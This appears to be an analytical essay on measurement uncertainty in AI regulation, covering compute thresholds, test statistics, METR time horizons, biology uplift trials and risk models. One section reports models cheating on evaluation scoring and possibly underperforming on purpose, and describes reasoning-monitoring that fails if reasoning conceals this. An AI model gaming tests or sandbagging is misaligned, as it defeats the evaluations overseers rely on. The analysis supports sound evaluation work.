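The Commission's guidelines set a 30% margin of error for compute estimates and require providers to document how they made them, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A margin without a confidence level can mean several things. For example, a developer might report 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 30% is the half-width of a 95% range, the range runs from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the probability that the true figure exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold is about 23%, assuming a normal distribution. If 30% is the largest possible error and every value in the range is equally likely, the probability is about 31%.

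If errors follow the bell curve, a regulator that wanted at most a 5% chance of missing a model above the threshold would have to act on any reported figure above about 0.8 × 10²⁵. That guard band, a fifth of the threshold, seems tolerable for a duty to notify.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. But a developer that gets 0.9 × 10²⁵ from one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ from the other has an obvious reason to report the lower figure, and the two are within 30% of each other. Requiring providers to report the higher figure would remove that incentive and add little burden.

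The margin of error matters more when a rule depends on a ratio. Under the GPAI guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). If the estimated share is 30% and each compute figure could be off by 30%, the true share could be from 16% to 56%. The guidelines provide fallback thresholds for companies that can't estimate the original figure.

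Outsiders know much less, because they have to infer the size of a training run from a company's chips, its spending or the finished model's performance. If an outsider's 90% range is a factor of three in either direction, a central estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ gives a range from 0.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁵. With the bell curve drawn on a logarithmic scale, which suits errors that multiply, the probability that the model exceeded the threshold is about 44%. The outsider could be 95% sure that a model was below the threshold only if the central estimate was under about 0.33 × 10²⁵, and 95% sure that it was above only if the estimate was over 3 × 10²⁵.

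Doubtful cases of this kind are common. The Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as one indication that a model is general-purpose. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, so more than a third of the candidates were undecided. Developers would see far fewer doubtful cases among their own models. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a 30% margin would leave about 13% of them in doubt at 10²⁵, compared with 48% for a factor of three.

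### Leading models below the Californian cutoff

Outside estimates can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that these operation counts include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

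A consistent error in the estimates changes the probabilities a good deal, and widening the range does not correct it. If the outsider in the example learned that such estimates were usually twice the true value, the best guess would fall from 0.9 × 10²⁵ to 0.45 × 10²⁵, and the probability of exceeding the threshold would fall from 44% to about 12%.

The disclosure also weakens the case for one of the checks that Erben and colleagues propose, which is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The developer of such a model might have lied about its compute, but it might just as well have better algorithms, and Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. An investigator would need the training records to determine which explanation was correct.

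The consequences for SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more serious, because most of the year's Claude models would fall below their 10²⁶ cutoff. Anthropic could still be covered, since training one model above the cutoff is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that a statement about "most" models allows for the largest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. But California's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller models, however capable they were.

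California can't easily correct this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes that narrowed the bill included excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation, so changing the cutoff takes new legislation. A state review in November recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If "all" includes companies whose models are below 10²⁶, such standards would make the threshold matter much less.

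This makes Europe's lower threshold look better. Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10²⁶, arguing that 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. If the Commission had followed their advice, most of the 2026 Claude models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk. The recommendation was reasonable given what outsiders knew in 2025, which shows the problem with choosing a cutoff from public estimates.

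### How fast the meaning of a cutoff changes

Even a perfectly measured compute total would correspond to a different level of capability each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so developers can reach a given capability with about a sixth of the compute a year later. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.3, equivalent to the Commission's 30% margin, in about 53 days, and by the outsider's factor of three in a little over seven months.

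The growth rate is uncertain because estimates depend on which models researchers compare. Starting from a model that used compute wastefully makes later progress look faster. Even if efficiency grew threefold a year rather than sixfold, the drift would still exceed the 30% margin in about three months.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. After 28 months of sixfold annual growth in training efficiency, a developer could match what 10²⁵ FLOP achieved then with about 1.5 × 10²³, which is close to the level at which the Commission begins to consider a model general-purpose. That figure probably overstates the change. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP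 but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A developer with little compute would therefore not get the full benefit of methods developed for large runs. With threefold annual growth, the equivalent would be about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, still less than a tenth of the threshold.

Whether a regulator should lower the cutoff in response depends on whether the cutoff is meant to mark a fixed level of capability. Erben and colleagues would rather use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and a cutoff with that purpose would normally rise as companies build larger models. They suggest reviewing it twice a year or setting it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. The automatic version would keep pace with spending, but one company's enormous, inefficient run could lift the cutoff above a rival's smaller but more capable model.

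OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so a limit on loss would not go out of date as algorithms improve, the way a limit on compute would. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

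### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds value the compute figure mainly because it is available early. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a mechanism for pausing large training runs, argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that capability tests can't detect unknown ways for a model to fail. They see compute as a measurable input that regulators can act on before dangerous abilities emerge. A developer has to reserve chips before there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that a model will exceed the threshold.

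The early figure is a lower bound, because developers may not have decided how much post-training to do. If a company plans 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and then, like DeepSeek, spends a fifth of the final total on later stages, the total will be 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To account for this, a regulator could ask developers to report any planned run above, say, half the threshold.

Checking the developer's figure from outside is harder than the defence implies. In the earlier example, a cloud company that rented out the 10,000 chips would know that the chips could have performed at most 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 12 weeks, so it could rule out a run of 3 × 10²⁵. To establish that the run passed 10²⁵, it would also have to know that utilisation was above 44% and that the customer used the chips to train a single model. If a developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud company to ask. Erben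 and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and a register of large computing clusters, but they expect thorough verification to be difficult without new laws or international agreements.

For a first filter, missing a model is a greater concern than a false alarm. In Europe, the Commission can designate smaller models, which acts as a second filter, and it can also change the threshold without full parliamentary approval, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note. Defending the threshold as a first filter therefore works fairly well for Europe but badly for California, where a model that the first filter misses never reaches a second one.

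The Commission still has to identify the models that the filter misses, and compute records won't help with that. Al Ramiah and colleagues' own proposal has the same problem. They concede that technical progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given test performance with less compute than before. Because capability tests are also imprecise, they call for "a substantial safety margin" until the science of testing improves.

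## How precisely tests can place a model relative to a capability threshold

The safety margin a capability threshold needs depends first on how many tasks the test contains. Suppose the threshold is a 50% pass rate and a model passes 7 of 20 tasks, or 35%. The 95% range for its true pass rate, meaning the rate it would reach on unlimited similar tasks, is about 18% to 57%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. If it passes 70 of 200 tasks, the score is still 35% but the range is about 29% to 42%, which places the model below the threshold, provided the test has no other problems.

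The uncertainty range shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Good tasks are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a contract-reading test with 510 labelled documents that cost an estimated $2 million. Tests of advanced or specialised abilities often have only tens or hundreds of tasks.

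### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how to calculate uncertainty ranges for language-model test scores. The practice has spread slowly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still describes reporting no uncertainty as part of "the status quo in the wild west of AI evaluation".

People who report a range usually calculate the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the pass rate and N the number of tasks, and extend the range 1.96 standard errors to either side of p. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For 7 passes in 20, it gives 14% to 56%, which is about right. But if the model fails all 20 tasks, p and the standard error are both zero, so the range is 0% to 0%, even though 20 failures don't prove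 that the model can never succeed.

Zero successes is an important case for thresholds, because it is the result a tester hopes for when trying to rule out a dangerous ability. The Wilson method, which keeps every true pass rate reasonably compatible with the score, gives a range of 0% to 16% after 20 attempts with no successes. It would take about 35 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 10%, and about 380 to bring it below 1%.

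Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods for calculating uncertainty ranges on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, in which they knew the model's true ability. Even with 100 questions, 95% ranges from the usual formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson ranges and simple Bayesian ranges did well at every test size.

A Bayesian calculation also directly gives the probability that a model's true pass rate exceeds a threshold. If the tester starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, 7 passes in 20 give a probability of about 9% that the true rate is above 50%. With 70 passes in 200, that probability is about one in 100,000.

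### Related tasks and unreliable graders

These calculations assume that the results on different tasks are independent. Tasks often come in groups, such as ten questions about one document, and a model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong. If N tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. If the 200 tasks above came in 20 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would carry as much information as about 36 independent tasks, and the range would widen from 29–42% to about 22–51%, which includes the threshold again. If the model always passed or failed all the tasks in a group together, the range would be the same as for 20 independent tasks.

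Repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has each model try each task several times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed on another third. On those tasks, a sixth attempt adds very little to the first five. Six attempts at each of 20 tasks therefore give far less information than one attempt at each of 120 tasks.

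Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the groups instead of the individual questions. That works when there are many groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that with few groups the corrected ranges were still wrong. They prefer a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which each group has its own pass rate and those rates scatter around an overall one. The analyst estimates the overall rate and the amount of scatter together, so uncertainty about the scatter appropriately widens the range. The model requires an assumption about the shape of the scatter, which is hard to test with only a few groups.

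*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes another Bayesian method, recommends choosing the width of the uncertainty range beforehand and sampling until the range is that narrow. A threshold policy could adopt this rule to keep developers from gaining by running a short, noisy test. The policy would have to require new tasks as well as new attempts, because a developer could otherwise narrow the range by rerunning the same few questions.

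Graders also make mistakes, and on open-ended tasks the grader is often another AI model. If the grader wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes, a model with a true pass rate of 35% would score about 40%. A longer test would only give a narrower range around the wrong number. People can grade a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the grader's error, then use that estimate to correct the score and widen the range.

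### What the scores leave out

The elicitation gap mostly makes tests underestimate what a model can do, because poor prompting can hide an ability but can't create one. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a large gap of this kind in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices AI models to help with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A company that tested only novices would have underestimated what a more skilled user could get from the models.

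A tester can try to reduce the gap between a model's measured score and what it could score with better elicitation. Before the main test, METR runs each new model on a small set of development tasks, where staff choose the software that gives the model its tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. The size of the remaining gap is a matter of judgement. If a tester thought better elicitation could add 0 to 15 percentage points, a range of 29–42% would become roughly 29–57%.

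Scores can also be too high if a model cheated or had seen the answers in training. METR's reviewers look for runs where the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. In its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and adds that the review caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. This is useful evidence, but "unlikely" is not given as a probability, and the review works only if the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. A score also doesn't show how much ability a model has hidden, which could be two points or fifty.

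When a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated and no longer puts an upper bound on the model's capability. A model that passes 20 of 20 tasks has a 95% range of 84% to 100% for its pass rate on similar tasks, but the result doesn't show how it would do on harder ones. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" of this kind in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either.

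Finally, a test may measure performance on its own tasks accurately but be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a single number with several of these problems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, not how long the model runs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

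METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human t hours as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the horizon, the task length at which the probability is one half, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To get the uncertainty range, METR draws random samples from its data, first of task families, then of tasks, then of attempts, and refits the curve each time. The range is the spread of the resulting horizons, and it takes related tasks into account because task families are sampled too.

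METR estimated in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If a threshold fell within that range, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for time horizons. At that rate, the range covers more than 14 months of progress.

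The range is so wide because the model was nearly too good for the test. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to bracket its ability. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 66 hours depends on extending the curve past all the data. METR staff urged caution about the figure, and one of them, David Rein, called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI.

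Adding long tasks to a test suite narrows the uncertainty range. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Three weeks later, METR published the result for its successor, Opus 4.6, whose upper bound was 5.5 times the estimate. METR has warned on its page since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

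The published range covers error from the choice of tasks but leaves out several other sources of error. In March, METR (2026) estimated the size of some of them. In November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times humans take to complete the tasks, which METR had treated as exactly known.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | In METR's range? |
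|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | No |
| Random noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower at the frontier; anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible | No |
| Ignoring humans' failed attempts | Horizons should be 28–47% higher | No |
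| Systematic error in human times, as large as the differences between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | No |

Some of these corrections would partly cancel each other out. METR found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally left the result inside the published range, but that range is very wide. ErnestScribbler calculates that including the uncertainty in human times widens the range by only another 14%, but that figure doesn't cover a systematic error, which would shift every horizon in the same direction.

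A model's estimated time horizon can also fall when the model passes more tasks. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, and those failures flattened its fitted curve. When METR's analyst altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve now fit better. This would be a serious flaw in a legal threshold at 10 hours, though it may not matter much on a chart of progress over several years.

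A time horizon is also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the results for 26 models and let difficulty vary more flexibly with the time tasks take humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has even steps. If so, a safety margin of "half the threshold" could represent a lot of progress at one point on the scale and very little at another.

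The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the level shifts the estimated date when models cross a given threshold by about five months. That error is tolerable for a forecast, but less so for a decision about whether to release a particular model next week.

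Even a perfectly measured time horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with those that OpenAI and Google reported from internal use. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, since Naam had to infer the METR figures from another index and the companies' staff chose different kinds of work. But unless such mismatches account for most of the difference, it is larger than any uncertainty range METR has published would allow.

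METR has since changed the test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results on a new set of tasks. Newsroom America reports that some were much longer than before and others more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to the work covered by thresholds for automated research, but they need human graders, whose disagreements add another source of error.

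### How errors carry into a ratio

Thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern how much a model helps people. To measure that, researchers compare a group that has the model with a group that doesn't, and often report the ratio of their success rates. Both rates have sampling error, and the lower rate usually adds more uncertainty to the ratio.

Suppose 60% of the assisted group and 20% of the unassisted group succeed, each with a 95% range of ±6 percentage points. The ratio of the success rates is 3. The relative errors are 10% for the assisted group and 30% for the unassisted group. If they are independent, they combine as √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Applied on a logarithmic scale, this gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.1 for the ratio. The unassisted group contributes 90% of the variance, so recruiting more people there would narrow the range far more than adding them to the assisted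 group.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. The assisted novices also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. If a company had set its threshold at twice the unassisted accuracy, this result would have crossed it under any decision rule. If the threshold were five times the unassisted accuracy, the best estimate would be below it and the upper bound above it, and the exceedance probability would be about 23%, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Even a range this wide can show whether a threshold has been crossed, as long as the threshold isn't too close to the estimate.

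### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for a sensitive biological procedure. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Assessors judged success without knowing each participant's group.

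Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% with a conventional two-sided test.

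Results on individual tasks were more favourable to AI, whose users had higher success rates on four of the five. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Both ways of counting are defensible, so a company that chose between them after seeing the results could choose whether its model counted as crossing a threshold.

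After the trial, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which pools the tasks while allowing for differences between them and between participants. It estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was below 1, because the model also uses results from the individual tasks, where AI users generally did better. Pooling is sensible when the raw ratio depends on nine people, but it assumes that help with easier tasks is informative about help with the whole procedure, which is what a regulator would mostly care about. AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so AI may help novices get further without helping many of them finish.

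The choice of test mattered more than the sampling error in either study. The 95% range from the computer tasks, 2.63 to 6.87, doesn't overlap with the one from the laboratory, 0.74 to 2.62. The first ratio measures accuracy on questions and the second measures success at the bench, and a task that 55% of people complete unaided can't show more than a 1.8-fold improvement. Still, someone who predicted the laboratory result from the computer tasks would have been badly wrong, even after allowing for the error bars.

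The laboratory result also has an elicitation gap. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models. On one task they struggled to get accurate answers from them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got better results from the same models. The models tested are also no longer the latest. Hong and colleagues published six months after the trial ended, and Anthropic complains that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

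### Which errors belong in the range

A tester can calculate the errors that show up as variation in the data. Results vary between tasks, attempts, participants and graders, and the size of this variation indicates how much the result might differ in another sample. A published range should include all four sources of variation and should not treat related tasks as independent. Methods for calculating such a range exist and are easy to run.

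Estimating other errors requires evidence from outside the scores. METR could estimate the noise in its human completion times because several people had attempted some of the same tasks. A developer could record how much earlier models' scores rose in the months after their first tests because of better prompting and tools, and extend the top of the range accordingly. Past gains may not predict future ones, so the developer would do best to publish the range both with and without the extension, to show readers how much of the width comes from judgement.

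This doesn't work for deliberate underperformance, because the only known past cases are the ones testers caught. There is also no general conversion from test scores to real-world ability, as the two biology studies show. Testers can describe their checks, what those checks might have missed, and the direction of any resulting error. The range then holds under stated conditions, namely the prompts used, similar tasks, and a model that did not deliberately underperform.

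Sometimes the whole range is a judgement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated AI progress at Anthropic to be about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is also a doubling (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If METR thinks the true figure is as likely to be above its estimate as below it, the probability that progress exceeds the threshold is about one half, and a narrower range around the same estimate would not change that.

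## How uncertain estimates of harm are

Estimating harm from even a perfect test score requires estimating how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they limit harm itself. A risk threshold also helps a company allocate its safety resources consistently, without committing it to safeguards that may soon be outdated. But the estimates are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a motive to produce low ones. Setting the limit also requires weighing a model's harms against its benefits. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would for now use risk thresholds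 mainly to help set capability thresholds.

To set a capability threshold this way, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the paths to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. Uncertainty about harm becomes uncertainty about where to put the threshold. Suppose expected harm doubles with every 10 points on a test, and the estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. The threshold could then be 40 points too high or too low. The method helps mainly because the company can make the estimate before it has a finished model to release, which gives outsiders time to examine it.

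### A risk model with three stages

The average yearly loss from warehouse fires, for example, is the number of small fires that start, times the share that spread, times the cost of each fire that spreads. Suppose an assessor gives a median and a 90% range for each of these three quantities.

| Quantity | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Small fires a year | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Share that spread | 2% | 0.4% to 10% |
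| Loss per fire that spreads | $1 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |
| Average yearly loss (calculated) | $200,000 | $12,000 to $3.2 million |

The last row comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each of the three inputs from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, multiplies the three values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result.

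Each input could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction, and the product by a factor of 16. Multiplying the three lowest values, and then the three highest, would give a much wider range, from $1,600 to $25 million. But the loss would reach those extremes only if the inputs were all at their lowest or all at their highest.

The mean of the simulated losses is about $840,000, more than four times the median. A result ten times the median is $1.8 million above it, while a result a tenth of the median is only $180,000 below it, so high results raise the mean much more than low ones reduce it. The highest 5% of results contribute about half the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on the upper ends of the ranges, which assessors usually know least about.

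If a rule limited the average yearly loss to $500,000, the warehouse would meet the limit using the median but not the mean. The probability of exceeding the limit would be about 29%. A risk threshold therefore has to specify which statistic to use.

The calculation also assumes that the three inputs are independent. But the warehouse might hold flammable stock that is missing from its records, which would make fires more frequent, more likely to spread and more expensive. If the three inputs always rose and fell together, the 90% range would widen to the full $1,600 to $25 million and the mean would be around $14 million, although the median would still be $200,000. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

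### Asking experts about cyberattacks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), by the research organisation SaferAI, estimates the probability that a criminal group succeeds at one step of a cyberattack, developing and deploying malware. Cybersecurity experts look at the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model can solve from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They estimate the group's chance of success with that model. Repeating the question with progressively harder tasks produces a table that converts a test result into a probability.

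The experts make their first estimates alone, discuss them, and then estimate again. If they still disagree, the researchers combine the answers mathematically. The choice of formula can change the result a good deal. If one expert says 1% and another 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%, but the geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, is about 4.5%. Publishing the individual answers alongside the combined figure would show readers that the experts disagree by a factor of 20.

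*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends this to complete risk models. For each input, an expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds. A risk model with 20 inputs would require 100 estimates from each expert in each round. That is a lot of work, and SaferAI's method also uses language models as simulated experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a related SaferAI study with nine attack scenarios. A human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Simulated experts cost little, but they may have been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different experience.

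Part of such an estimate can be compared with real events, because breach reports, vulnerability databases and penetration tests contain evidence about how often attackers succeed at each step. But a threshold depends on how often attackers would succeed using a hypothetical model, which this evidence can't directly confirm.

Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and SaferAI chose its protocol partly to reduce this overconfidence. Overconfidence narrows the final range and can also make the expected harm look much smaller than it is. If each input in the warehouse example could really be off by a factor of 10 instead of 5, the medians would stay the same, but the mean loss would be about $3.7 million instead of $840,000.

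Leading models have also reached the top of the table from Cybench, which gives the same probability to every model that can solve the hardest task. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models already scored about 93%.

Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network for cyber thresholds, which can represent dependencies between steps. The probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that influence it, so evidence about one changes the estimates for others. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that a new model doubles the success rate of phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The analyst also estimates a 70% chance that reports of phishing will rise if the model has this effect, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If reports then rise, the analyst's estimate that the model has this effect increases from 20% to about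 37%.

One example applies the method to AI-assisted phishing, breaking general claims about the threat into measurable variables. Benchmarks, red-team exercises and other evaluations supply the evidence. The example shows how to build a threshold but does not set a definitive one. The method could work well with a criterion like that of the AI company Magic, whose policy refers to cutting the cost of discovering unknown software flaws at least tenfold. The network could then estimate the probability that the reduction is tenfold or more.

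Real incidents can update the network too. Jackson and colleagues cite an attacker with limited skills who used an AI agent against 17 organisations in one month, and a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Both cases show what AI-assisted attackers can do, but they provide little evidence of how often such attacks happen, because Anthropic reported both and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

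### Estimates in bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses wide probability bands instead of precise values. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and the parts of society it could affect, and list ways each might lead to harm. They break each scenario into steps and estimate how likely each step is given the earlier ones. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could use that as partial evidence of how likely one step is.

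The assessors then place the whole scenario in one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom band covers odds longer than one in a trillion. A table converts each combination of likelihood band and severity level, of which there are six, into a risk level from 0 to 9.

Wide bands avoid false precision. Two assessors who estimate a probability at 2% and 5% don't have to resolve the difference, because both figures fall in the same band. Borderline cases remain, since estimates of 8% and 12% fall in different bands. Uncertainty also still multiplies when estimates are combined. If each of three steps is known only to within a factor of ten, the product could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000.

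When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method takes the highest well-justified estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk. This adds a safety margin whose size depends on the number of assessors. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the highest of five estimates would typically be about 15 times too high, and the highest of ten about 35 times. Two teams could therefore give the same system different risk levels just because one team was larger.

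The overall score for a system is the highest risk level of any scenario. This keeps a serious danger from being averaged out, but it ignores how many dangers there are. If a hundred independent scenarios each have a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one will happen is almost 10%, but the highest probability of any single scenario is still one in a thousand.

Experts from high-consequence fields reviewed the method for Wisakanto and colleagues. The spreadsheet version was in initial user testing in 2025. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart, that estimates for events without precedent are hard to validate, and that different teams may reach different results. They think rough estimates are still better than calling a risk "plausible", because assessors who make estimates have to write down their assumptions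 and evidence.

### A shared threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to derive thresholds that all companies could share. Companies' current thresholds are hard to compare, and a company with a loose threshold puts pressure on its competitors to loosen theirs. For misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the probability of success and the damage per success. They want to isolate the harm that AI adds.

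For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attacks a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. At a 60% success rate and $4 million per successful attack, the additional attacks cause $12 billion in damage a year. Adding nine other kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion if the public can use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

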